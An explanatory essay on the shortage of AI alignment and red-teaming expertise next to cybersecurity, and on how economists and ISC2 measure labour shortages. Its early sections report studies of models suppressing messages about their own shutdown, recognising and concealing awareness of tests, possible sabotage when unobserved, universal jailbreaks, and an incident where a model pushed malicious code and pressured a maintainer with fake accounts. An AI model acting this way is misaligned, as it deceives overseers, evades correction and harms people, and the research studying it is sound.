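# The shortage of AI alignment and red-teaming expertise compared with cybersecurity, and how such shortages are measured

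## What alignment researchers, AI red-teamers and security staff do

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and check whether they do. AI red-teamers probe a system for harmful, unsafe or exploitable behaviour before others find it. The term "red-teaming" comes from cybersecurity. Cybersecurity staff protect computer systems, networks and data, and some of them test defences by simulating attacks.

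AI safety organisations say they cannot find enough qualified people. Cybersecurity employers have said the same for more than a decade, and there is far more data on their field. People disagree about how many people do each kind of work, whether that is too few (economists use "shortage" more narrowly than employers do), and how any shortage affects the quality of the work. One task from each occupation illustrates what the missing people would do.

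### An experiment on whether a model behaves differently when watched

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, researches the risks of advanced AI. It studied more than 30 leading systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In one of its experiments, a language model works as an office assistant and decides which messages a chief executive should see. One message recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers record whether the model suppresses that message, and whether it behaves differently when the scenario implies that a person will review its actions.

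Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, put 23 models through 11 scenarios of this sort. They varied 12 features independently of one another, including the hint of human review, a threat to replace the model, and the calendar date in the scenario. A second language model, working from a written description of the behaviour in question, judged each run. With more than 600,000 runs in hand, the team fitted a logistic regression, which gives the probability of misbehaviour as

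P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))))

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the features, b is a baseline for the model and scenario, and each c is what one feature contributes. The equation measures changes in odds, which suits rare behaviour. A rise from 1 to 2 percent and a rise from 33 to 50 percent both roughly double the odds, though the first is 1 percentage point and the second is 17.

The statistics are standard, but avoiding what the team calls circular analysis is harder. In the first versions of the scenarios the models typically never misbehaved, so the researchers adjusted the scenarios until some did. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. A scenario chosen for an extreme result will tend to give a milder one after almost any change, so the drop doesn't show that the model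 wants to preserve itself. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, setting that goal against what the humans wanted, telling the model not to do things humans would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult. Implied human review was not among them. This doesn't show that being watched has no effect on models' behavior, because a model that takes the whole scenario for a test has reason to expect to be watched whether or not the scenario implies human review.

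Researchers also need to know whether a model suspects it is being tested, and much recent work addresses this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated coding assistant built for such tests. On ordinary tasks, models could barely tell its transcripts from real use, and the best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models spotted the simulation more easily when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test, unprompted, in 12.7 percent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. The team found no sabotage but acknowledged that a model could have passed if it sabotages only when confident it won't be caught.

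A model's spontaneous comments are also a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified test settings 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for its predecessor. The rate of spontaneous mentions fell from 11 percent for the predecessor to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives the same figures for mentions but puts the recognition rates at 80 and 72 percent. Asking the model afterwards is also flawed, because the question changes what the model is responding to.

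The remaining option is to examine the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from prompts in real use. But a classifier can detect where a prompt came from without showing that the model recognised it as a test. To address this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model on about 164,000 synthetic documents so that it would print a section sign whenever it took a prompt for a test. They then trained it to stop discussing whether prompts were tests in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign gave them a label for each answer, but none of the three families of detection methods they tried could reliably recover that label.

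A researcher can also directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) did so by editing a model's internal activity as it ran. In one model, 17.7 percent of responses showed awareness of a test before the edits, which could lower that share to below 1 percent or raise it to 57.9 percent. This work requires someone who can train and alter language models and who is suspicious of their own results.

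### Probing a chatbot for dangerous answers

A red-teamer's daily work can be much less like research. In a typical exercise described by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, testers are told what the model must not do, then prompt it repeatedly, switching strategies, until it does so or they run out of time. The forbidden output might be abuse or help with making a biological weapon. The most valuable find is a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an improvement of about 40 times.

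That figure depends on the testers as well as the model. A weaker team would have taken longer, which would have made the model look safer. CSET notes that a red-team exercise can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, although readers often take "we red-teamed it" as a guarantee.

Someone then has to judge how much the model's answer would help an attacker. A page of confident laboratory instructions may be wrong, freely available elsewhere, or exactly the step an attacker lacked. A biologist's training helps more than prompting skill in telling these apart. Judging whether a chatbot manipulates people or encourages self-harm calls for knowledge of psychology. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop agreed that no best practices yet existed for AI red-teaming. They did not fully agree on its definition either, since some red-teamers now use the term for safety testing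 that doesn't imitate an adversary. Anyone counting AI red-teamers therefore has to choose a definition first.

### Testing a company network for weaknesses

In cybersecurity, the equivalent job is penetration testing. *Penetration Testers*, an entry in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, defines it as evaluating network security through simulated cyberattacks that use an adversary's tools and techniques. Testers gather intelligence on likely weaknesses, try to get into networks, web applications or individual computers, and report what worked and how to fix it. The entry rates documenting the findings as the most important task, at 96 out of 100, and trying to gain access to systems at 84.

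In a security test, the tester either reached the target, such as a payroll database, or did not. A colleague who repeats the steps should usually get the same result, whereas chatbots often answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt.

Most security staff defend systems rather than attack them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* lists the duties of the main US occupation as watching networks for breaches, maintaining firewalls and encryption, checking for vulnerabilities, writing reports and planning for recovery after a disaster. A claim that a country lacks cybersecurity workers is mostly about people who do this work, so readers can infer little from it about how many could break into a system, let alone a language model.

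### Where the work overlaps

People in all three jobs benefit from habitually asking how a system could fail and who would gain if it did. They also share many ordinary software skills. Souly and colleagues built their realistic coding assistant using a technique familiar to penetration testers. They intercepted and inspected the requests that the commercial product Claude Code sent to its developer's servers, then reconstructed its tools from what they saw.

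Sometimes one incident requires both kinds of expertise. In July 2026 AISI found that models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) responded partly by improving the isolation and monitoring of its test environments, which is security engineering. It also investigated why the model had overstepped its limits, which is alignment research and requires skills that people learn little about from working on firewalls.

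The gap between the fields is widest in machine-learning research, which includes training models, interpreting their internal activity, and designing informative experiments. The gap may be narrowing in the work of judging unpredictable outputs. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, surveyed them about AI in 2026. In results that NIST (2026) presented at a July webinar, 63 percent said they spent more time than a year earlier reviewing or validating what AI systems produce. But checking a security tool's alerts is different from judging whether a chatbot's chemistry is dangerous, and the skills would have to be compared directly to determine how much AI red-teaming security staff could do.

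### How people get in

Someone who wants to work in cybersecurity can look up what to study. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US information security analysts typically have a bachelor's degree in computing or a related subject and some experience in a related job, often network administration. Many employers prefer candidates with a professional certificate, and some people enter the field with a high-school diploma plus certificates and training. The US Department of Labor has also approved apprenticeships with titles including "Penetration Tester" and "Hardware Hacker", according to O*NET. In Britain, Skills England's *Cyber security technical professional* sets out an approved occupation. Employers including BT, IBM and BAE Systems helped write its standard.

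An unusually detailed description of the work supports these routes. The US standards agency NIST maintains the NICE Framework, a common vocabulary for cybersecurity jobs and training. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) contains 962 statements of tasks, 693 of knowledge and 556 of skills, which the framework groups into work roles and areas of competency. Employers can use these statements to write job adverts, and colleges can use them to write courses. In April 2026 NIST removed "Skill in allocating resources" as overly broad, merged several duplicates, and added a role for managing risks in technology supply chains.

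The framework includes a competency area for AI security, but it does not cover alignment. The original wording, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security* from CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, describes securing AI against attack, containing it where people use it, and countering the threat from AI or users with malicious intent. NIST updated this competency area in December 2025. Containment is close to some alignment work, but it is a different activity from finding out why a model misbehaves or whether its outputs conceal information it has about being tested.

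Alignment research has no comparable list, and no certificate that employers across the field accept. Newcomers often come through fellowships. The best known is MATS, which pairs aspiring alignment researchers with established ones who supervise them on a research project for several months. Fellows leave with a piece of research and a mentor willing to vouch for it. Employers rely on both, along with their own trial tasks. The few employers are the large AI companies, AISI, some universities and non-profits, and third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a company's models or review its safety claims. Of these, METR comes up most often in arguments about staffing. It is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do on their own and whether this makes them dangerous.

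The lack of credentials may partly reflect the field's youth or neglect, but examinations also need agreed correct answers, and CSET's workshop could not identify any agreed best practices for red-teaming. References and personal supervision, unlike certificates, work best for people whom established researchers already know, so able outsiders may be hard to spot. When an AI safety organisation reports that it can't find qualified people, part of the problem may be the difficulty of recognising them.

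### Why official statistics miss the field

Governments count workers by occupation, and they can count an occupation only once it has a code. The US list, the Standard Occupational Classification, has 867 detailed occupations, and federal agencies that publish occupational data must use it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* distinguishes a job, which is the work one person does, from an occupation, which is a group of jobs with the same core tasks. Workers whose tasks match no detailed occupation go into a residual category with "All Other" in its name.

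Information security analysts have their own occupational code, 15-1212, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics can put their number at 182,800 in 2024. Penetration testers have no such code, although O*NET describes them separately. *Data sources for Penetration Testers*, a page on the US government careers site My Next Move, shows that the data from other sources, including pay and projected growth, are for "Computer Occupations, All Other". The official figures therefore don't show how many Americans work as penetration testers.

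Alignment researchers and AI red-teamers have no occupation code either. An alignment researcher would probably be classified under "computer and information research scientists", along with people who improve search engines or chip designs. A red-teamer could be classified with the security analysts, under "All Other", or with the biologists, depending on what the employer wrote on the form. The national totals include all of them, but nobody can count them separately.

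Official estimates of the wider AI workforce can measure a large group spread across many occupations, but they do not distinguish people who make models more capable from people who check whether models are safe. The OECD measures how often job adverts in each occupation ask for AI skills, then applies those rates to employment in that occupation. The UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* also uses existing occupation codes, and estimates that 158,000 jobs in Britain directly involved AI in 2024.

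Britain's Office for National Statistics has tracked cybersecurity professionals as an occupation only since 2021, under code 2135, and without that code there would be no such series. Socura, a security company with an interest in the subject, read the official survey as showing close to 84,000 cybersecurity professionals by June 2025, almost three times as many as in December 2021. It is unclear how much of that growth is new people and how much is existing staff whose job titles changed to match the code.

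To get its own US occupation code, an occupation needs evidence of its duties, job titles, training, types of employer and number of workers. Either the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau must also be able to collect data on it through general surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sets no minimum size, and a small occupation concentrated in a few industries or places may qualify where a larger, scattered one would not. That might help AI safety, much of which is based around San Francisco and London, although American surveys would not cover the workers in London. Neither the perceived importance of the work nor the number of people who write in to support a proposal affects the decision.

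The timetable is also slow. The first round of public comment on the next revision of the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) closed in August 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* tentatively schedules the final list for 2027 and its first use by agencies for 2028. The government intends to consider revisions every ten years after that, so an occupation left off this list would probably have to wait until 2038.

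## How economists define and detect a labour shortage

An exact headcount of alignment researchers would not show whether there are too few of them. Economists have argued about how to define a labour shortage since the 1950s, when many Americans believed their country was short of engineers and scientists. The best-known studies from that time examined much the same market but reached different conclusions about whether it had a shortage, partly because they used different definitions.

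### What counts as a shortage

Some people define a shortage as having fewer workers than a goal requires, an approach economists call social demand. Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Demand and Supply*, gave the example of a country that wants 10 percent more engineers than a hostile power has. They didn't try to measure such shortages, because nobody agreed on the goal. In 1988, a US government commission on nursing considered counting the nurses that patients clinically needed, but found no objective way to do it, according to Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *Occupational Labor Shortages*.

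Arrow and Capron (1959) objected more sharply in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*. In a passage that Barnow and colleagues quote, they argued that people who say a nation needs more engineers are really worried about "a shortage of demand", meaning that employers could hire more engineers but don't want to at the going rate. ISC2's estimate of the cybersecurity workforce gap is largely a social-demand figure, and any claim that the world needs many times more alignment researchers because of what advanced AI could do is also a claim about social demand.

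Such a claim may still be correct. An AI company would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe its model caused, so it may want fewer safety researchers than the public would choose. The remedy would then be to fund more posts or require companies to create them. Without those posts, most of the additional researchers trained would not find jobs.

Blank and Stigler preferred a definition they could test, in which a shortage exists when the number of available workers grows more slowly than the number employers want to hire at recent salaries. Salaries then rise, and employers give some of the work to cheaper, less well-trained people. If America had lacked engineers, their pay should have risen relative to other workers' pay.

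Engineers' salaries had mostly fallen relative to the average earnings of all employees, and in the early 1950s the ratio was about a third lower than in 1929. Engineers' relative pay rose only slightly after the Korean War began. Between 1950 and 1956, starting salaries rose 51.5 percent for engineering graduates and 49.4 percent for graduates in all fields. Blank and Stigler found no evidence of a substantial shortage.

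Pay is a fair test of a shortage only if workers can move and employers compete for them, so Blank and Stigler checked both. About 25 percent of established engineers had changed industry at least once between 1939 and 1946, and 30 percent had moved to another state. The largest private employer employed only about 2 percent of the country's engineers, too few to hold down pay across the profession.

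Barnow and colleagues define a labour shortage more broadly, as a lasting state in which employers in a particular place at a particular time want more workers than are willing to work at current pay and conditions. This covers cases that Blank and Stigler's test would miss, such as when the number of willing workers falls while demand stays the same, or when a legal limit stops pay from rising. However, no single statistic corresponds to this definition, and whoever uses it has to decide how long a shortage must last to count.

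### Arrow and Capron's model of a lasting shortage

In a textbook market, higher pay soon removes a shortage. Arrow and Capron asked what happens if pay takes time to adjust while demand keeps growing. Their article came out of a larger study at the research organisation RAND, *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers* (Alchian, Arrow and Capron, 1958).

A simple version needs only a few symbols. Let W be annual pay in thousands of dollars and X the number of unfilled posts, meaning the posts that employers want to fill at current pay minus the workers willing to fill them. Suppose that:

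- at any given level of pay, employers want g more posts each year;
- each unfilled post pushes annual pay up by k thousand dollars a year;
- each extra $1,000 of pay removes e unfilled posts, because more people want the work and employers want fewer of them.

The supply elasticity measures how strongly the number of available workers responds to a rise in pay, with both changes expressed as percentages.

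Pay rises by k·X each year, which removes e·k·X unfilled posts. Growing demand adds g. So

yearly change in X = g − e·k·X

If X starts at zero it grows, but as it grows pay rises faster and removes more of it. X stops changing when the two terms are equal:

X = g / (k·e)

Pay then rises by k·X, which equals g/e thousand dollars a year. The shortage lasts as long as demand keeps growing at this rate, even though pay goes up every year.

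The numbers below are invented to illustrate the equation. In every row, employers want 300 more posts each year. In the first row, each unfilled post adds $100 a year to pay (k = 0.1) and each extra $1,000 of pay removes 10 unfilled posts (e = 10).

| Case | k | e | Unfilled posts once X settles | Yearly rise in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 10 | 300 | $30,000 |
| Pay attracts few people | 0.1 | 2 | 1,500 | $150,000 |
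| Employers raise pay twice as fast | 0.2 | 10 | 150 | $30,000 |
| Employers raise pay slowly, but pay attracts many people | 0.01 | 100 | 300 | $3,000 |

When few people can respond to better pay, as would be the case in a field where competence takes years to acquire, the shortage is five times as large and pay rises five times as fast. The difference is hard to detect early. After one year the starting case has about 190 unfilled posts and the case with e = 2 has about 270, a gap that an observer could easily attribute to chance. After ten years they have about 300 and 1,300.

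If employers raise pay faster, the number of unfilled posts falls but the eventual yearly rise in pay doesn't change. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, proved this in a more general model, and also proved that actual pay always stays below the level that would fill every post. In the starting case, the gap between the two settles at $30,000. With e = 2 it would reach $750,000, but the straight-line equations are no longer believable by that point, because employers would have dropped many of the posts or found another way to do the work.

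The first and last rows may help explain why economists could disagree about American engineers. Both have 300 unfilled posts, but pay rises by $30,000 a year in one and $3,000 in the other. Someone who looked only at pay might overlook the second shortage. Engineers' relative pay rose a little after 1950, so Blank and Stigler's figures can't rule out a shortage of Arrow and Capron's kind in that period. The long decline in relative pay before then is harder to reconcile with the model.

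g also needs adjusting if the workforce is growing for reasons other than pay. Arrow assumed for simplicity that supply was not shifting, but noted that his results still hold if it shifts upward more slowly than demand. In AI safety, g would then be the growth in posts minus the growth in people whom fellowships and universities bring in regardless of pay. If training programmes expand as fast as budgets, the model predicts no lasting shortage.

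Arrow's paper was mainly about several markets at once. Engineers, mathematicians and physicists could partly replace one another, so when demand rose for one group, pay would usually rise eventually for all of them, including groups for which demand had not grown. Barnow and colleagues describe a case from the 1990s in which oil companies wanted more pipeline workers and shipyards lost shipfitters, who have many of the same skills. Many alignment researchers could get jobs making models more capable. If AI companies compete harder for people to do that work, safety organisations may have to pay more and have more unfilled posts, even if they have not created any new ones.

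Employers have ordinary reasons to be slow to raise pay. Those who seldom recruit may not know the going rate. Paying new staff more usually means paying existing staff more, sometimes in other occupations too, and the increase is hard to reverse. Barnow and colleagues list what employers tend to try, roughly in order of preference. Employers first advertise more widely and ask for overtime, then relax their requirements, reorganise the work, buy equipment or train people. Raising pay comes near the end, just before contracting the work out or turning it down.

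### Vacancies without a shortage

It takes time to fill a job even when plenty of people could do it. Suppose an organisation has 100 posts, 15 people leave each year, and each replacement takes four months. On average, five posts will be vacant. A US state official told Barnow and colleagues that people there used a vacancy rate of 5 percent or more as a rule of thumb for a shortage. This organisation would meet that threshold without having any trouble recruiting.

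Growth has the same effect. A field of 1,000 people that adds 250 posts a year and takes four months to fill each will have about 83 of those new posts empty at any time, in addition to any vacancies left by departures. Poor matching makes the wait longer. The right candidate may live in another country, lack a visa or never hear of the job, and in a field without recognised certificates an employer may interview someone suitable and not realise it.

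Vacancies may also persist because an employer has the power to set pay. Suppose a laboratory pays ten researchers $200,000 each, and the next recruit would come only for $210,000. If everyone must receive the same pay, hiring the eleventh researcher costs $210,000 plus ten raises of $10,000, or $310,000. A laboratory that values the extra work at $300,000 will leave the post empty. It would still hire someone at $200,000, and would truthfully say in a survey that it can't find anyone.

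Economists call an employer in this position a monopsonist. Barnow and colleagues cite a textbook that describes such shortages as "more apparent than real" and true monopsony as probably very rare. Monopsony is more plausible in AI safety than in 1950s engineering, because a handful of organisations employ a large part of the field. But most alignment researchers with machine-learning skills can also work elsewhere in the technology industry, which limits how far a safety employer can hold down pay. Employers can also attract new hires with signing bonuses, which don't oblige them to give existing staff a raise.

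Some vacancies stay open because employers ask for more than the job needs, such as a degree from a prestigious university, a habit they adopt when applicants are plentiful. *Is there a skilled labor shortage?*, from the US think tank Equitable Growth, draws on the work of the management scholar Peter Cappelli to criticise claims of shortage that treat pay, vacancies and job requirements as fixed. But entry requirements don't always fall when workers are scarce. Barnow and colleagues found that US pharmacy and physical therapy, which had both recently had shortages, were moving to require doctorates.

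A high hiring bar is easier to defend in work where a weak employee does harm, as when a poor red-teamer reports that a dangerous model is safe. If an employer that complains of too few qualified applicants can show that people just below its bar do the job badly, the scarcity is real. Without such evidence, an outsider can't tell whether qualified people are scarce or the employer is too cautious.

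A charity that would hire five more researchers if a donor paid for them has no vacancies in the economic sense, however useful those researchers would be. By contrast, an employer that has the money but may not offer market pay can face a shortage. US federal agencies, for instance, could generally hire new economists with doctorates only at a fixed pay grade, and they ran short when the market paid more. By Barnow and colleagues' definition this is a shortage, but one confined to those agencies. Blank and Stigler similarly argued that if the Air Force held down the salaries its contractors paid, those contractors might lack engineers while other firms had enough.

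Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Advertisements for Engineers*, note that many people took the growth in newspaper advertising for engineers as evidence of a shortage. The Air Force, however, had the right to review its contractors' salaries. Blank and Stigler thought that if the Air Force used that right but left advertising alone, this would largely explain the growth, because a contractor that couldn't offer more money could still buy a bigger advertisement.

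### How training lags turn scarcity into glut

Blank and Stigler observed that the number of new engineers in any year depends on what students expected three or four years earlier, when they chose their course. Those who graduated after the Korean War began had started their degrees in the late 1940s, when people worried about having too many engineers. Military research pushed up demand soon afterwards.

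A shortage can lead to too many people training, and then too few, a pattern economists call a cobweb after the shape it makes on a graph. In an invented example, a profession hires 100 new entrants a year at $100,000, and then demand jumps, raising pay for the same 100 people to $120,000 each. Each $1,000 above the old salary attracts 0.8 more students, and each extra graduate lowers starting pay by $1,000. The next class therefore has 116 graduates, whose pay falls to $104,000. Fewer students then start training, so the following class has about 103 graduates, who earn almost $117,000. The swings shrink until pay settles at roughly $111,000. If each $1,000 attracted more than one extra student, the swings would grow.

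In this example, students assume that today's pay will last. If they foresaw the larger class, fewer would enter the field and the swings would be smaller. A review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes a model of the market for engineers. The economists Ryoo and Rosen, who developed the model, tried several assumptions about what students expect. They found that the supply of engineers responded strongly to changes in demand. The usefulness of such a model for forecasting depends on how accurate the expectations are.

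Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003) warned in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* that training more scientists and engineers would be destabilising unless the number of jobs also grew at least ten years into the future. The warning matters most where demand depends on one source of money, such as a government, which can withdraw funding as suddenly as it provides it. Freeman and Salzman describe how the US effort to overtake the Soviet Union in space suddenly raised demand for engineers and physicists.

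In AI safety the lag varies with the job. A fellowship can turn a capable machine-learning engineer into a junior alignment researcher within months, so a shortage of junior staff could quickly become a surplus. Learning to direct a research programme and supervise others takes years, and the number of existing supervisors limits how many newcomers can learn at once. Barnow and colleagues describe a similar limit in nursing, where a lack of instructors restricts the number of nurses. They also warn that one specialism can be short of people while the rest of the occupation has enough. A surplus of COBOL programmers doesn't help an employer who needs people to program in a modern language. AI safety could easily have too many junior applicants and too few research leaders at the same time.

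### What the indicators can and cannot tell

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) wrote that no single measure of occupational shortages exists, and warned that employers can have vacancies even when there is no shortage. Analysts therefore combine several signs.

| Indicator | What a shortage tends to do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pay growth compared with similar jobs | Raise it, as employers compete for staff | Productivity or competition from a related field can also raise pay. Legal limits or slow employers can keep it flat during a shortage |
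| Vacancy rate and time to fill a post | Raise both | Fast growth, staff turnover and slow or demanding recruitment do the same. An employer may advertise only at a wage too low to attract anyone |
| Applicants per post | Lower it | One person may apply for many posts, and most applicants may be unqualified |
| Hours worked | Raise them, as employers rely on overtime | Staff may already be at their limit. Total hours also rise when employers successfully fill their posts |
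| Turnover | Raise it, as rivals hire one another's staff | People also leave because of stress, poor management or short contracts |
| Employers' reports | More employers report difficulty | Employers may gain from claiming a shortage, and may not say what pay they offered |

Barnow and colleagues point out that employers may claim a shortage when they want more visas for foreign workers, and deny one when they are bargaining over pay. Employers' forecasts can also be wrong. Blank and Stigler checked a survey in which firms and government agencies forecast that they would employ 15.2 percent more engineers by the end of 1952. The next year's survey showed a rise of only 6.0 percent. A real shortage could have caused part of that difference, since employers who can't find engineers also hire fewer than they planned. But many of the firms had forgotten to allow for engineers who would leave,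 and the forecasts for 1953 were much closer after the organisers improved the survey's instructions.

The Migration Advisory Committee's *Assessing labour market shortages* (2017) sets out an unusually detailed official method. The committee, made up mainly of economists, advises the British government on which occupations should have easier access to foreign workers. In 2008 it chose 12 indicators, based on employers' reports, pay, employment and hours, and the balance between vacancies and jobseekers. For most of them, the threshold was 50 percent above the figure for the median occupation. If pay in the median occupation had risen by 4 percent, for example, an occupation would need a rise of 6 percent to pass. The committee treated passing most of the indicators as statistical evidence of a shortage, which it then weighed against evidence from employers and others.

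Under this method, some occupations would pass even in a deep recession because they would still lie well above the median. From 2010 the committee fixed its thresholds at 2008 levels, so that fewer occupations would pass when the whole economy was weak. The committee lost two of its 12 indicators in 2012, when the government stopped publishing vacancy figures by occupation, and later turned to job advertisements collected from websites.

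The Migration Advisory Committee's *Shortage Methodology review* (2023) dropped a combined score, which ranked occupations on nine indicators, in favour of four charts for people to judge separately. These show pay after inflation, total hours worked, online vacancies per 100 employees, and the number of people who used to do the job but are now out of work. According to Barnow and colleagues, the US Department of Labor commissioned an index that scored occupations from 7 to 49 but never adopted it.

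More recent statistics have been no more decisive. The Migration Advisory Committee considered 82 occupations below degree level for its *Temporary Shortage List* (2026) and received workforce plans for 46 of them. Its indicators "rarely pointed conclusively to shortage", and it relied mainly on evidence in the plans, although much of that was weak. It recommended 28 occupations, giving many the benefit of the doubt. These were large, long-established jobs with official codes. The wider labour market was also slack, with 0.4 vacancies per unemployed person in early 2026, compared with a record 1.0 in 2022.

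### Applying the tests to a field of about a thousand people

AI safety employs on the order of a thousand people, funded mostly by philanthropists, governments and a few companies. Even the professions that worried American planners in the 1950s were much bigger. *Supply and Demand for Mathematicians and Physicists* (Blank and Stigler, 1957) describes both professions as small, yet the 1950 US census counted 7,359 mathematicians and 11,520 physicists.

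General labour surveys would be nearly useless for a field as small as AI safety, even if governments gave it its own occupation code. The Migration Advisory Committee discards any figure based on a sample of fewer than 25. A survey that reached one worker in a hundred would find about ten people in AI safety, spread over several countries. Official figures on pay, hours and turnover would therefore all rest on samples too small to use.

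Unemployment figures would also miss most of the people who could move into alignment research. The committee counts people who used to work in an occupation as its potential workers, which makes sense for welders or nurses. But most potential alignment researchers have never worked in the field. They are machine-learning engineers, physicists or security specialists with jobs elsewhere.

The vacancy rate in AI safety is easy to calculate because someone could list every open post by hand. But in a field of a thousand, one company opening 40 posts would raise the rate by about four percentage points, and one donor withdrawing could cancel as many posts. In Arrow and Capron's model, demand grows steadily, while demand in AI safety may depend on a few grant decisions and company budgets each year. A single year's vacancy rate is therefore weak evidence of which way the field is heading.

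Pay figures are informative only with a good deal of context. Average pay could rise because an AI company gave its researchers valuable shares, even if a non-profit offered the same salary as the year before. Government bodies may be unable to match either employer, and donors may object to charities paying as much as software companies. METR's pay offers show what one non-profit is willing to spend, but an analyst would need to compare them with what its candidates could earn at an AI company.

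Applicants per post and employers' complaints can still be used as evidence of a shortage, but both need checking against hiring records. Application counts can overstate the number of candidates, since 300 people who each apply for ten jobs produce 3,000 applications. More useful evidence would include how many different people applied, how many passed the same trial task, how many received offers, and why some refused. Employers in this field also raise money by describing how urgent their work is and how hard it is to staff, which gives them a motive to report a shortage, though their reports may still be true.

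Barnow and colleagues recommend using case-by-case evidence alongside vacancy data for occupations in general, and there is little alternative in a field this small. The most revealing evidence would come from an employer that raised its pay offer without changing its standards. If more people who passed its tests then accepted jobs, the earlier offer had been too low. If almost nobody did, even after the employer had advertised widely, that would be good evidence that few such people were available. The employer would also have to report where its recruits came from, because hiring someone from another safety organisation creates a vacancy there.

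## Surveys and job adverts in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is large enough to survey, and several organisations have done so for years. The most quoted result comes from ISC2, the certification body. *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) estimated that the world needed 10.2 million cybersecurity workers and had 5.5 million, a gap of about 4.8 million. The gap measures how many more people respondents say their organisations need to be properly secure. ISC2 warns that it is not an estimate of job openings.

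### How ISC2 reached 4.8 million

ISC2 began by asking 15,852 people responsible for cybersecurity at work about their own employers, in a survey run with the research firm Forrester in April and May 2024. According to ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024), 46 percent of respondents were in the United States and 25 percent worked for organisations with at least 20,000 staff. A quarter had no influence over hiring, and about one in seven spent less than a quarter of the working week on security.

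ISC2 estimated the national workforce by combining these answers with official counts of American businesses of each size. In a hypothetical example, if respondents at firms with 100 to 499 employees reported an average of three security staff, and the country had 100,000 such firms, the estimate for that size band would be 300,000 security workers. According to a method note by ISC2 (2024), it blended this kind of estimate with two others. One came from outside figures, such as those of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, adjusted to fit ISC2's definition. The other was projected from ISC2's own earlier estimates, so an old error could carry over into a new total.

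An earlier edition, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Stand Up to a Pandemic* (2020), gives some of the numbers behind such a calculation. ISC2 expected about 4,600 cybersecurity professionals per million American workers, and about 10,300 per 100,000 business establishments. It combined the results of these two methods with those of a third to get a US workforce of 879,157, though the last few digits mean very little.

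For other countries, ISC2 relied partly on US ratios because most had no reliable outside figures. It had acknowledged in *Strategies for Building and Growing Strong Cybersecurity Teams* (2019) that American staffing patterns may not hold abroad. It also scaled down its figures for firms with 50 or fewer employees, since many have no technical staff. There are so many such firms that a small error in this adjustment could add or remove many workers.

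ISC2 then calculated the gap:

gap = (posts wanted over the next 12 months − current workforce) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

If employers want 1,300 security staff and have 1,000, they are 300 short. If 120 people will enter the field this year and 50 will leave, the workforce will grow by 70, so the gap is 300 − 70, or 230.

Under the same equation, budget cuts can widen the gap. If a hiring freeze halves the number of people entering the field to 60, the gap in the example rises from 230 to 290, even though employers want no more staff than before. ISC2 argues that budget cuts don't affect the gap, because an organisation needs the same staff whether or not it can pay them. In the 2024 survey, 38 percent of respondents reported hiring freezes, 37 percent budget cuts and 25 percent layoffs in their security teams.

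ISC2 calculated the 10.2 million "needed" by adding its estimated gap of 4.8 million to its estimated workforce of 5.5 million (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). Subtracting the workforce from the total therefore gives back the same gap and doesn't test whether the estimate is right.

The two estimates also cover different countries. The workforce estimate covers 18 countries and excludes China and India because ISC2 lacked reliable data for them. The gap estimate includes both, and they account for 3.1 million of the 4.8 million gap, though only about 7 percent of respondents, or roughly 1,100 people, were in those two countries. In the 18 countries with both estimates, the gap was about 1.6 million, or 30 percent of the workforce. Dividing the published gap by the published workforce gives 87 percent, because only the gap includes China and India.

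ISC2 reported that the gap grew by 19 percent in a year while the workforce grew by 0.1 percent. In its country tables, these increases are about 763,000 and 4,400 people. China and India also account for 80 percent of the rise in the gap. Without them, the gap grew by 10 percent, which is still a large rise for a year when many employers were cutting back.

### The series since 2018

ISC2 introduced a new way of calculating the workforce gap in *Cybersecurity Professionals Focus on Developing New Skills as Workforce Gap Widens* (2018). It also began to count IT staff who spent at least a quarter of their time on security, whatever their job title. The 2018 study estimated only the gap, and ISC2 added an estimate of the workforce's size the following year.

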